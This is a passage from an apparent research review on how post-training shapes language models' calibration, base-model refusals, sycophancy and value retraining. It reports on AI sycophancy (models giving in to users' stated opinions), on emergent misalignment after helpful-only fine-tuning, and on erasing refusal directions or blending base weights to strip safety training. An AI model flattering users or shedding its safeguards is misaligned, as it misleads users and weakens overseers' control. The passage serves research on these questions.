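The gaps in more recent open models are often much larger. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) compared seven base models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 families with their instruct versions on MMLU-Pro, a harder test with up to ten options per question. ECE rose from 2% to 53% for Gemma 3 12B and from 6% to 45% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Accuracy changed by no more than 3 points in any pair, but the instruct models were far more confident. On graduate-level science questions, the Gemma models' average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90%.

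Models with a public checkpoint for each training stage give some idea of when calibration worsens. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested Ai2's versions of Llama 3.1 8B on medical exam questions and found an expected calibration error (ECE) of 14.9% after SFT, 25.1% after DPO and 25.2% after reinforcement learning. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2 7B on free-form answers to trivia questions and found an ECE of 16.3%, 19.6% and 21.2% after the same three stages. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found that preference optimization and reinforcement learning multiplied the number of confident errors by up to 13.7 in models from the Mistral and Llama families.

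How much fine-tuning damages calibration may depend on the specific training recipe as much as on the method. Xiao and colleagues excluded Meta's instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B from their experiments partly because it was already decently calibrated, and used Ai2's version, which wasn't.

### Why base models know how sure to be

Nobody trains base models to be calibrated, so it is a little surprising that they are. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain it by the way pretraining scores predictions. Take a model that is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60% of them. If each question is treated as a choice between right and wrong, its average loss is

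−(0.6 × ln 0.7 + 0.4 × ln 0.3) ≈ 0.696

If the model lowered its confidence to 60%, the loss would fall to about 0.673. Pretraining reduces the loss wherever there is an easy way to do so, and this adjustment is easy as long as the model can tell, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer.

To test the theory, the researchers asked models each question 50 times and grouped the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. They measured a model's confidence as the share of its answers that fell in the largest group. In more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, nearly all the base models, including the smallest, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence.

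Base models were not well calibrated on maths when they reasoned first. The theory also predicts this, since a model can't estimate its answer's probability until it has done the working. On grade-school problems, base models that reasoned were underconfident. Their most common answer was nearly always right, but it was only slightly more common than the next. Restoring the base model's calibration therefore wouldn't help much with the reasoning models that people now use most. Post-training also changes which stage of the reasoning gives the most useful confidence. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) found that SFT gives the best signal for stopping a line of reasoning early, while reinforcement learning gives the best one for combining several finished answers.

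Preference optimization and reinforcement learning don't use pretraining's loss, so they don't reward a model for matching its confidence to its accuracy. Xiao and colleagues link the overconfidence to mode collapse, which they think carries over to the answer letters in multiple-choice questions. Rewards can make the overconfidence worse. In research cited by *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), reward models gave higher scores to confident answers whether or not they were correct. Most benchmarks also give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out, so training a model for high scores trains it to guess.

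SFT uses the same loss as pretraining, and in Nakkiran and colleagues' comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B, the SFT version stayed much better calibrated than the DPO version. But SFT can still harm calibration. In the Llama and OLMo tests, ECE after SFT was 15% or 16%. One possible reason is that the theory predicts good calibration only on questions like those in the training data.

Part of the overconfidence comes from the chat format. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* describes a study in which instruct models were significantly more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own output than when the user supplied the same answer. This fits G. and Lindsey's finding that instruct models are less uncertain about text they wrote themselves.

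### Correcting the reported confidence

One way to repair a model's calibration is to adjust its output probabilities without changing the model itself. The standard method, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw scores for the options by a number τ before turning them into probabilities. If a model gives one of two options 95%, a τ of 2 reduces this to 81%. The same option still ranks first whatever τ is, so the answers don't change.

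Choosing τ normally requires questions with known answers. Luo and colleagues' method, DACA, works without the answers by picking the τ that brings the instruct model's probabilities closest to the base model's. It uses only questions on which the two models choose the same answer. When they disagree, the low probability that the base model assigns to the instruct model's choice can push τ up almost without limit, which leaves the corrected model underconfident.

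DACA reduced the ECE of Gemma 3 12B on MMLU from 23.7% to 8.6%, slightly better than the 9.7% from ordinary temperature scaling with a small set of known answers. It also reduced GPT-4o's ECE on medical questions from 21.2% to 7.0%, using Gemma's base model as the reference. A different company's base model can't restore GPT-4o's own pretrained calibration, so DACA must work by taking a reasonable level of confidence from the reference model.

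Leaving out the disagreements wastes a lot of data, since the typical pair of models disagreed on 29% of the medical questions and 47% of a set of maths problems. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SupportCal*, put them back with smaller weights. (Linhan Luo, who led this work, was not on the team behind DACA.) The weight depends on how much support the instruct model's choice gets from its own base model and from a few other base models. Suppose its own base model gives that choice 30% and its favourite 40%, a ratio of 0.75, and the average ratio among the other base models is 0.8. The question then counts 0.75 × 0.8, or 0.6 times as much as one on which the models agree. These are some of the results on medical questions:

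| Instruct model | ECE, uncorrected | With DACA | With SupportCal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 50.4% | 9.2% | 2.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30.1% | 3.9% | 3.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.1% | 3.0% | 2.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 37.2% | 6.2% | 5.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 20.6% | 3.6% | 3.4% |

Most of the improvement comes from using a base model as a reference. The refinement helps one small model a great deal but most of the others only slightly.

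Free-form answers are harder to calibrate. Tan and colleagues feed the instruct model's answer to its base model and use the average probability the base model gives its tokens as the confidence in that answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, this lowered the expected calibration error on trivia questions from 17.3% to 3.1%. On questions people had typed into Google, the error fell only from 45.3% to 24.6%, which is still poor.

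To get the same figure without running the base model, they also trained a linear map from the instruct model's last internal state to the base model's, then used the result to score the answer. This worked almost as well, with an average ECE of 18.6% across the tests against 16.4% for the full base model. It also worked on question sets it hadn't been trained on, where ordinary temperature scaling did much worse. For OLMo 2 7B, it reduced the ECE on trivia to 5.8% after SFT, 2.7% after DPO and 3.1% after reinforcement learning, so the later stages hadn't made the lost calibration harder to recover.

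Tan and colleagues conclude that calibration information is "not entirely lost" in post-training. I think they are right, because the map can use only information in the instruct model's state.

But that information doesn't change the instruct model's answers, which the model still generates from the old, overconfident probabilities.

A low ECE after a correction can also be less useful than it looks. *BAS* (2026) reports that a correction fitted to known answers cut several models' ECE on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, from 60–90% to low single digits. Models that overconfident must have been wrong most of the time, so giving every answer the same low confidence would also have produced a low ECE, without helping anyone tell right answers from wrong ones.

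### Recalibrating the model itself

A corrected confidence figure is enough for a user who wants to know which answers to check. A group that wants the model to respond differently when its confidence is low, such as by hedging or asking a question, needs to change the model. Researchers have shown this is possible in a few settings, mainly multiple-choice tests and stated confidence in reasoning problems. They haven't shown that an instruct model can regain its base model's calibration in general.

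Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned four aligned models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with their correct answers. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 14.2–20.1% to 2.4–6.5%, and accuracy rose by 1 to 4 points. On science questions from a separate test, ECE fell from 8.5–13.3% to 2.3–6.9%. The models' scores as general assistants hardly changed.

The training used the ordinary next-token loss, and adding an explicit penalty for miscalibration made little difference. This fits Nakkiran and colleagues' theory, in which the same loss produces calibration in pretraining. More intensive training, which also covered the text of the questions, raised the accuracy of Ai2's Llama model from 62% to 83% but left its ECE at 9.0%. These figures all come from single-letter answers, so it is unclear whether the models also became better calibrated in conversation.

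Other researchers train models to state their confidence in words. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) adds a round of SFT on calibrated statements of confidence before reinforcement learning. On one set of maths problems, this lowered the ECE of an existing method from 29.1% to 8.8%. On unfamiliar tasks, the SFT round alone brought the model's average confidence closer to its accuracy but made that confidence less useful for telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The chance that a correct answer got a higher confidence than an incorrect one fell from about 66% to 61%, where random guessing would give 50%.

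The most direct way to bring back a base model's calibration is to mix some of the base model back in. Hu and colleagues blended the weights of base and instruct models in different proportions, which requires no training. These are the results for Gemma 3 12B:

| Share of instruct model in the blend | ECE on MMLU-Pro | Accuracy on MMLU-Pro | Instructions followed | Score for avoiding toxic text |
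|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (base) | 2.4% | 42.4% | 19.4% | 43.2 |
| 50% | 26.5% | 44.1% | 47.5% | 43.3 |
| 70% | 35.2% | 43.2% | 55.5% | 54.6 |
| 90% | 43.0% | 41.4% | 76.2% | 58.2 |
| 100% (instruct) | 53.3% | 39.8% | 77.1% | 86.4 |

An even blend was more accurate than either parent model and halved the ECE, but it followed far fewer instructions. The 90% blend kept nearly all of the instruction following but recovered only about a fifth of the lost calibration. Blending worked better for other models. For Llama 3.1 8B, a 90% blend cut the ECE on a set of reasoning tasks from 19.8% to 7.4% with no loss of accuracy.

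İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving INSTRUCT Models for Free*, found a similar trade-off in abilities. In all 18 models they tested, reducing the instruct model's share of the blend improved performance on tasks learned from a few examples in the prompt. The blends that did best on these tasks were usually worse at answering open-ended requests, by 16 points for Llama 3 8B but by less than 1 point for Llama 3.3 70B.

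The last column of the table shows that blending just 10% of the base model into Gemma erased about two-thirds of what post-training had gained in avoiding toxic text, far more than it recovered in calibration. Hu and colleagues argue that this creates no new danger for the public, because anyone can already download the base model. But a group that wants a trustworthy assistant with different values would have to test the blend's safety again from the start, and it can use the method only when the developer has released the base model.

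## How much of the assistant is already in a base model

Starting from the base model, or blending some of it back in, makes sense only if the base model is free of assistant behavior, and many recent ones aren't. Web pages now contain a lot of chatbot text, and many developers add instructions, example answers and other models' reasoning to the training data before post-training. As a result, some base models refuse harmful requests or give in to a user's opinion before they are trained as assistants.

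The main thing base models lack is a settled character. A base model can write as an assistant when a text calls for one, but it rarely does so by default, and post-training still determines much of how it behaves in that role.

### Base models that refuse

In 2024, interpretability researchers gave 100 harmful requests to three base models (Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Meta's original LLaMA 7B) and to their chat versions. They laid out each request as a conversation between a user and an assistant, and counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot". The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, compared with 90% for the chat versions. Small changes to a prompt can change a base model's answers a lot, so the exact rate is not very informative, but it is clearly well above zero.

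People discussing these results suggested two explanations. One is that the models learned to refuse from ChatGPT's answers, many of which have been posted online since its release in November 2022. The other is that the developers' choice of pretraining data made refusals more likely. Google filtered Gemma 2's data to reduce the risk of unsafe text, which probably removed many examples of people complying with harmful requests. Alibaba mixed instruction data into the pretraining of Qwen2 and used earlier Qwen models to write some of the other text. Alibaba may have done something similar for Qwen 1.5.

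Neither explanation works for LLaMA, which refused about half the requests even though its web text dates from before ChatGPT's release. Pythia 12B, a research model with even older training data, refused 13%, but it refused all of them when the prompt began by describing a helpful and polite assistant. These older models' refusals were also worded differently. They were often short and blunt, or said that the model didn't understand the request or couldn't carry it out. People often say such things online, and an assistant is the sort of character who might decline to help with a crime.

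The researchers also tested whether base and chat models refuse by the same internal mechanism. Adding the refusal direction to the base models' activations raised their refusal rates to over 88%. Erasing the direction removed nearly all refusals from the Gemma and Qwen base models, but it didn't work on LLaMA. Post-training therefore seems to have strengthened an existing mechanism in the newer Gemma and Qwen models and changed more in the older LLaMA.

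*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) gives post-training a larger role. It compares the direction that controls refusals in the finished model with its nearest precursor in the base model and finds a cosine similarity of only 0.155. This is about twice the value expected by chance, so the precursor is real but weak. But the part of the model that represents moral matters forms during pretraining and undergoes only one moderate shift in post-training. How much of the refusal mechanism a base model already has probably depends on the model and its data.

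Refusals in the base model are a fairly small problem for value re-specification, since they are the easiest part of the assistant to change. But because the base model can already refuse, a refusal in the group's finished model doesn't prove that the old developer's post-training has survived.

### Knowing the role without playing it

A base model can contain a lot of information about the assistant without behaving like one. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, counted the assistant's stock phrases in the training data of two families of open models. "As an AI language model" never appears in the 383 billion tokens of the Pile, which was used to train Pythia. It appears 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma, a newer pretraining collection, and 2,664 times per billion in the example answers that Ai2 used for SFT.

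Šekrst then followed OLMo 2 1B through its training. The base model referred to itself as an AI in 1.8% of its continuations, mostly when the prompt asked for a story. After SFT on about 0.65 billion tokens, the figure rose to 31.1%. The model had already learned about AI characters from four trillion tokens of pretraining, and a much smaller amount of SFT made it speak as one far more often.

Even then, the SFT model's new self-description was quite shallow, in that it depended heavily on the format. When Šekrst removed the chat template, the share fell from 31.1% to 7.1%. These models are very small, though, and a larger one with more post-training might keep its identity better.

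Other work also finds that parts of a character exist in the base model before the character does. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for internal directions that correspond to traits such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In OLMo 3 7B, these directions formed within the first 0.22% of pretraining, or about 13 billion tokens, and could still steer the finished instruct model. Lu and colleagues similarly traced most of the Assistant Axis to helpful human characters in the base model, with the idea of being an AI added later.

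A base model can have a direction for sycophancy without being sycophantic, since it needs to represent flattery to write a convincing courtier. But every base model trained on a wide range of text can represent the assistant's traits, so a group can't avoid them altogether by choosing a base model. The group's own training will have to select among them.

### Instruction data in mid-training

Developers deliberately add instruction data to mid-training, whereas chatbot text gets into web data by accident. *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2's technical report on the models, lists the contents of this 100-billion-token stage. About 6% is instruction data, including a sample from the SFT data of Tülu 3, Ai2's earlier assistant. Another 8% is reasoning written by other models, such as Alibaba's QwQ and Google's Gemini. After this stage, the base model has already been trained on a billion tokens of an assistant's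 example answers.

If "as an AI language model" appears about as often in that billion-token sample as in the version of the same data that Šekrst counted, the Olmo 3 base model was trained on the phrase roughly 3,000 times during mid-training.

Ai2 added this material partly to prepare the model for post-training, but it also improved the base model. In a test on an intermediate version of the mix, including instructions and reasoning raised the average score on base-model benchmarks from 48.8 to 50.7, and the maths score from 43.1 to 48.7. A developer who leaves such data out to keep the base model cleaner will probably get lower benchmark scores.

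The base model already contains the content of the assistant's answers, but not their usual format. When the researchers trained on examples with the chat template's turn markers, the base model produced the markers in its own answers. Its score on grade-school maths fell from 49% to zero, mostly because the grading software could no longer read the answers. The researchers therefore left the template out and separated messages with blank lines.

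Assistant-style text also influenced the first stage of pretraining, though less directly. Ai2 saved its question-and-answer and chat data for later stages, but it used a classifier to decide which web pages were good enough to include or repeat. The classifier's examples of good text included two collections of chatbot conversations, UltraChat and WildChat, so pages that read like a chatbot's answers may have been more likely to be included. Nobody has measured how much this affects the base model's style, and the effect could be small because the examples also included other kinds of text.

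Mid-training can be very similar to SFT. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes training base models on records of AI agents at work. These records alternate between the agent's actions and the output of the tools it uses, such as test logs and file contents. The model learns only from the agent's turns, as in SFT, because also training on the tool output lowered its score on a test of fixing real software bugs by about 10 points. A developer could release the resulting model as a base model because it hasn't been post-trained, but it has already learned to act as an agent.

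### When models start giving in to users

People usually blame sycophancy on preference training, because raters tend to reward answers that agree with them. If preference training were the cause, base models would not be sycophantic. Huang and Cai (2026) tested this prediction in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, using 741 checkpoints from 30 open models, including 504 from pretraining.

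Each test begins with a short story in the first person. In one, the narrator makes cookies for a friend and swaps the chocolate chips for peanuts, because the friend is deathly allergic to nuts. The researchers write the assistant's first answer themselves, either "wrong" or "acceptable", so that every checkpoint starts from the same position. The user then states the opposite opinion, and the researchers measure how likely the model is to switch. For comparison, they repeat the test with a neutral remark in place of the opinion. The score, which they call capitulation, is

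S = (chance of switching after the opposing opinion) − (chance of switching after the neutral remark)

averaged over both first answers and 240 stories. It is zero if the opinion makes no difference, and 1 if the model never switches after the neutral remark but always does after the opinion. Because the researchers try both first answers on every story, the score measures how easily the model gives way, and a model gets no credit for switching to the right answer.

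The three models that Huang and Cai examine most closely began capitulating at different points in training. In OLMo 3 7B, capitulation rose from 0.24 to 0.59 in the first 2,000 steps of mid-training, which introduced the instruction data. In the 3.7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon, capitulation was already present at the first checkpoint they could measure and showed no clear trend over the 53 checkpoints before post-training. In Apertus 8B, it stayed low through 15 trillion tokens of pretraining, then rose from 0.10 to 0.27 during SFT.

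The rise in OLMo 3's score reflects more than a greater eagerness to please. Before mid-training, the model switched its answer 46% of the time even after the neutral remark, which is close to guessing. A score of 0.59 is possible only if that rate fell to 41% or less. The model apparently became somewhat better at keeping its answer after a neutral remark and much more likely to drop it after an objection. Both changes could come from learning how conversations work.

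A separate measure, deference, is how far the model moves towards whichever side the user takes, even when the user agrees with its first answer. The finished OLMo 3 base model scored 0.42 out of a maximum of 0.5, so it already shifts strongly towards the user's stated opinion.

Instruction data is a likely cause in OLMo 3, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Apertus had instruction-style sources in its pretraining mix and still barely gave way before SFT. The models differ in the type, amount and timing of their data, and Huang and Cai say they can't isolate one ingredient. The OLMo 3 result also comes from plain-text conversations with "User" and "Assistant" labels. When Huang and Cai used the chat template instead, the early checkpoints failed a basic comprehension test, so no comparison was possible.

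Post-training changed the amount of capitulation less than one might expect. Across 29 models, the typical change between the base and final versions was 0.11, with some models capitulating more and others less. In OLMo 3 7B, the Instruct version capitulated a little less than the base model, and the Think version a little more.

### Which questions a model gives in on

Two models can switch answers equally often when a user objects, but on different questions. In the peanut story, the chance that Hermes 3 would switch rose from 12% to 94% after the user objected to the first answer. For Meta's instruct model, made from the same Llama 3.1 8B base, it rose only from 49% to 60%.

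Huang and Cai investigated where this pattern comes from by using earlier checkpoints to predict which stories would affect the final model most. A score of 0 means a checkpoint's response to pressure adds nothing to what its behaviour without pressure predicts, and 1 means it predicts the final pattern perfectly. The typical base model scored 0.03. For the two main OLMo 3 7B models, the SFT checkpoints scored 0.53 and 0.89, and the DPO checkpoints scored 0.92 and 0.91.

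The base model predicts so little because the set of stories it yields on usually hasn't settled. In most of the models, even neighbouring pretraining checkpoints yielded on different stories, after the researchers accounted for answers that change without any pressure. Pretraining can therefore teach a model to yield without determining which stories it yields on. SFT and DPO then train it on specific answers to specific users, which probably teaches it when to agree and when to keep its answer.

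In five OLMo 3 RL-Zero models, which skipped SFT and DPO, the base model predicted the final pattern much better, with scores from 0.33 to 0.94. Further training therefore doesn't necessarily change the pattern. The change seems to depend on the example answers and preference pairs, which weren't used to train these five models. In K2-Horizon, by contrast, the pattern was fairly stable during mid-training but still predicted little about the final model.

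A group that starts from the OLMo 3 base model will therefore get a general readiness to agree with users, but very little of the pattern in Ai2's finished assistants. If it wants a model that holds to its values under pressure, it still has to train for that. Results for another assistant from the same base are a poor guide, so it also needs to test its own model. The DPO checkpoint of the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 correctly identified 90% of the stories in the most vulnerable fifth, while another assistant from the same base identified 50%.

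### Trinity Large before its instruction data

Arcee AI has released a checkpoint of a large model from before the stage of training when developers usually add instruction data. It is one of three checkpoints of Trinity Large that the company released in January 2026. The model has 400 billion parameters, with 13 billion active per token. According to Arcee AI's *Trinity Large*, Preview is a lightly post-trained assistant, Base is the finished base model after 17 trillion tokens, and TrueBase is a copy from the same run at 10 trillion tokens, with no instruction data.

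Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-TrueBase* explains that the company made the extra release because most base models already contain instruction data or early alignment work, so researchers can't easily see what a large model learns from pretraining alone. VentureBeat adds that companies could align the model themselves without inheriting the biases and formatting habits of someone else's chatbot, a reason closer to value re-specification.

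Training data with no instruction data can still include text written by models. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) says that the company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic data for the run, mostly by having models rewrite web pages. Arcee sampled 17 trillion tokens from the full mix of 20 trillion, so about 40% of Trinity Large's training data was probably machine-written.

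The report doesn't say how much synthetic text was in each phase. If it was spread evenly, TrueBase was trained on about 4 trillion tokens of it. If it was concentrated at the end, TrueBase was trained on less, but still some. The second and third phases held 7 trillion tokens in total, so even if they were entirely synthetic, the first phase would have contained more than a trillion synthetic tokens, and TrueBase was trained on most of that phase.

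The kind of rewriting also matters. Sirovatka and colleagues mention turning web pages into question-and-answer pairs and giving text a more instructive tone. Neither counts as instruction data, but both resemble what an assistant writes. VentureBeat reports that the aim was to condense information, not to teach the model to talk like a larger one. That may well be true, but a model that rewrites a page usually leaves some of its own style in it. TrueBase therefore isn't a record of how people write, though it is probably the cleanest recent checkpoint of its size.

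The label on a download page is weak evidence of whether a finished base model was trained on instruction data. The page for Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Base* lists its instruction data as "None", but also describes the checkpoint as including context extension, the stage that teaches a model to handle longer texts. According to the technical report, the data for this stage included instruction-style examples to preserve the model's ability to follow instructions.

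Choosing the earlier checkpoint costs a good deal of ability, especially in maths:

| Test | TrueBase, 10 trillion tokens | Base, 17 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 81.0% | 83.3% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 78.5% | 82.6% |
| Harder knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 51.6% | 66.0% |
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 80.4% | 91.4% |
| Competition maths (MATH500) | 48.2% | 65.2% |
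| Short Python programs (MBPP+) | 81.0% | 88.6% |

TrueBase can recall nearly as many facts as the finished base model but is much worse at using them to solve problems. It also handles only about 8,000 tokens at once, compared with about 512,000 for the finished model. Some of the difference comes from the finished model's additional 7 trillion training tokens, which contained more maths and code. Some may come from annealing, in which developers gradually lower the learning rate so that the weights settle. Arcee recommends the finished base model for fine-tuning.

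The missing stages could be an advantage for a group with enough hardware, because it could do the mid-training itself and include text about its own values. Computing needs grow roughly with active parameters times tokens, so mid-training TrueBase on 100 billion tokens would take about as much computation as the 3-billion-parameter models with constitutional reflections. In practice it would take more, since all 400 billion parameters have to fit in memory. Nobody has tried this, so it's unknown whether values added at this stage would last.

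### Who releases base models

There is still a reasonable choice of base models, although Lambert's remark that fewer developers release them is right about some of the largest models. Academic and non-profit developers such as Ai2 release the most. The makers of Apertus have also published checkpoints from pretraining. Hugging Face, which runs the main site for sharing models, has done the same for its small SmolLM3 model.

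Commercial developers differ in whether they release base models. Besides Ministral 3, Mistral released base and instruct versions of Mistral Small 24B, which *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) compares. The Chinese company Zhipu released a base version of GLM 4.5, which Arcee used as a benchmark for Trinity. DeepSeek also releases base models, but OpenAI withheld the base model that gpt-oss-20b-base was meant to reconstruct.

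Alibaba has released some of its base models but not others. When it released Qwen3 in 2025, it left out the base versions of two of the largest models, with 32 billion and 235 billion parameters, although both existed. Interconnects' *Qwen 3* quotes Alibaba's claim that the 32-billion-parameter base model performed as well as the previous generation's 72-billion-parameter one. A user who asked for the weights in *Two of the base models are missing* pointed out that Alibaba had also published test results for the 235-billion-parameter base model. Users asked for the 32-billion-parameter one on Hugging Face at least three times over several months. Alibaba did release base models for the next generation, including one with 9 billion parameters.

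Developers more readily explain why they release a base model than why they withhold one. Arcee says it released TrueBase for research and custom alignment, and its chief executive told VentureBeat that large American organizations wanted an alternative to Chinese models. Developers may hold back a strong base model because a rival could add its own post-training and sell the result. They may also worry about releasing a model with no safety training, though withholding it protects little if anyone can remove the refusals from the instruct version for a few cents.

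A group that wants to avoid the old assistant should look at what a base model was trained on as well as whether it's available:

| Base model | Assistant-style data before post-training |
|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | About 14% of mid-training was instructions and other models' reasoning |
| K2-Horizon | Instructions and agent transcripts in mid-training |
| Apertus | Instruction-style sources in pretraining |
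| Trinity Large TrueBase | No instruction data, but probably trillions of tokens of rewritten text |
| Trinity Large Base | Rewritten text, and instruction-style data in context extension |
| Qwen3.5 35B Base | Control tokens already built in |

The control tokens in the last row are special markers, probably including those of the chat template. HackerNoon describes them as convenient because users can fine-tune the model with LoRA without first teaching it the markers. But the model may also have already learned what an assistant's turn looks like, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to start from a model with no assistant training.

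## Training new values into a base model and into an instruct model

The most direct way to choose between a base model and its instruct version as a starting point is to give both the same further training and compare the results. Few researchers seem to have done this, and most of those who did measured ability. Khursheed, Sosis and Roger studied refusals and misalignment in their work on helpful-only models, and another set of experiments looked at how strongly a model expresses concern for animals. Neither tested which starting point makes the new behaviour harder to remove.

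### Ability

Before building a scientific model with 241 billion parameters on top of Alibaba's Qwen3, Shanghai AI Laboratory compared the base and instruct versions of a small model as starting points. *Intern-S1* (2025), its report on the scientific model, describes how the team fine-tuned each version, either directly or after more pretraining. The instruct version ended up ahead only in coding. The team guesses that post-training had taught it new coding skills but in other subjects had only made existing abilities easier to use, which fine-tuning can also do for a base model.

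The team also worried that an instruct model's narrower range of answers would limit reinforcement learning, which can reward only the answers a model tries. On a set of maths prompts, the entropy of the model's predictions was 0.19 when training started from the base model and 0.15 when it started from the instruct model. The team thinks it could close this gap by adjusting the training settings. The instruct model had also received extra pretraining, which may explain part of the gap. Entropy on maths prompts is also weak evidence about variety of opinion.

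In *Training LLMs with Reinforcement Learning for Intent-Aware Personalized Question Answering*, Amirizaniani, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained the base and instruct versions of three models to work out what a person wants when they ask a question. For example, someone who asks whether to quit a job may want a comparison of the options or help with burnout. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how well it covered what mattered to that person.

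| Model | Instruct, before training | Base, before training | Instruct, after | Base, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.383 | 0.416 | 0.450 | 0.457 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.546 | 0.536 | 0.579 | 0.575 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.519 | 0.526 | 0.595 | 0.607 |

The final scores are within about 0.01 of each other, though elsewhere the paper gives the trained Gemma base model 0.585, which would put it ahead. So on a narrow task with a clear reward, starting from a base model seems to hurt performance very little. Neither study tested whether the models trained from a base checkpoint also worked as general assistants.

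### Compliance training from a base model

The helpful-only results in the earlier sections came from finished assistants, but *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* also describes runs that start from open base models. In some runs, the researchers taught the models to follow instructions using only transcripts of harmless maths. The models then followed instructions on other subjects, but some often refused harmful requests. The transcripts contained nothing to refuse, so the refusals probably came from the base models, many of which have already learned from assistant-style data.

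In other runs, training base models to comply with harmful requests often caused more emergent misalignment than the same training did in instruct models.

Both results weaken the simple argument for using a base model, that it is a clean slate. A group that chooses a base model to avoid the old assistant persona may still get an assistant's refusals. The group also gives up something that seems to make instruct models less likely to turn malicious.

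The persona selection model suggests what that something might be. To use invented numbers, suppose an instruct model puts 99% of its weight on a helpful character and 1% on a malicious one, while a base model puts 80% and 20%. If a harmful answer is ten times as likely to come from the malicious character, a single example raises that character's share to about 9% in the instruct model and 71% in the base model. The same data could therefore have a much larger effect on a model with no settled character.

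OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* supports the same conclusion. It reports that interpretable internal features associated with a helpful assistant suppress the misalignment.

Refusal training doesn't seem to protect the model from becoming misaligned. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* compares two versions of GPT-4o, one with ordinary safety training and a helpful-only one that OpenAI trained on data without refusals and then rewarded for answering everything. After fine-tuning on the same incorrect answers, both versions became misaligned to a similar degree. Any protection that finished assistants have probably comes from their general training as helpful assistants.

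A group that trains a base model to care about animals has less reason to expect this problem, because its examples don't give the model evidence of malice. But the style of the examples may matter a great deal. A reader of the helpful-only study who had run similar experiments reported that neutral compliance caused much less misalignment than obedient or enthusiastic compliance. If the group starts from a base model, a careless tone in its data could shape the model's whole character.

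### Adding a weight difference

There is a compromise between the two starting points. The group trains the base model, works out how much each weight changed, and adds those changes to the instruct model:

θ_new = θ_instruct + (θ_trained − θ_base)

Here θ_base stands for all the weights of the base model, θ_trained for the same weights after the group's training, and θ_instruct for the weights of the instruct model, the developer's finished assistant. Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the base model and 0.58 in the instruct model, and the group's training lowers the base model's weight by 0.03, to 0.47. In the new model, that weight is 0.58 − 0.03, or 0.55.

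The same sum can be written as

θ_new = θ_trained + (θ_instruct − θ_base)

The difference in brackets is everything the developer's post-training changed. Researchers call it a chat vector, and *GIFT* (2026) describes several uses of it. Some researchers pretrain a base model further on another language or subject, then add the chat vector so that the model can follow instructions without new post-training. Others have transferred such differences from one version of a model to the next, for instance from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1. Shadow-FT, which uses the other form of the equation, trains the base model and adds the resulting update to the instruct model, because training an instruct model directly can be unstable.

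*GIFT* proposes refining the method by weighting each token in the base model's training according to the instruct model's confidence in it, so that the resulting update fits the instruct model better.

Adding the two sets of changes may not work, because a model's weights interact and changes that are harmless separately could interfere when combined. The method also requires both the base and instruct checkpoints. It can protect the assistant from damage, but because it adds back all of the developer's post-training, it restores the old assistant's character along with its skills.

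### Animal welfare before and after post-training

*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test of values. The researchers train models on synthetic documents, such as news articles and evaluation reports, that describe an AI with a particular belief or behaviour. One set of documents gives a model a concern for animal welfare.

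Nutter and colleagues trained four versions of Qwen3 14B, all starting from the base model. They trained the first on the animal welfare documents and then post-trained it on 200,000 examples of chat, science and software engineering. The second was a control, with ordinary web text in place of the documents and the same post-training. They made the other two from the control, one by training it directly on the documents and the other by adding the weight difference that the documents had produced before post-training, a method they call grafting.

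To measure the value, they gave each model 200 questions designed to bring it out and had another model grade the answers from 0 to 100. They also measured how consistent the model's preferences were. They asked it to choose between pairs drawn from 500 items, fitted a probability P that it prefers item x to item y, and averaged

|2P − 1|

over the pairs. This measure, called decisiveness, is zero if every choice is a coin flip and 1 if the model always makes the same choice. A probability of 90% gives 0.8. Multiplied by 100, it appears in the last column:

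| Version of Qwen3 14B | Expression of the value | Grade-school maths | Decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, no animal welfare documents | 29 | 82% | 18 |
| Documents before post-training | 46 | 92% | 16 |
| Documents after post-training | 66 | 3% | 11 |
| Weight difference added after post-training | 72 | 65% | 14 |

Training the instruct model directly on the documents produced a much stronger value than training the base model on them before post-training, but the instruct model lost nearly all its ability to do grade-school maths. Slower training reduced this loss only by weakening the value. The directly trained model also started to treat invented companies and drugs as real, which the model trained before post-training hardly did.

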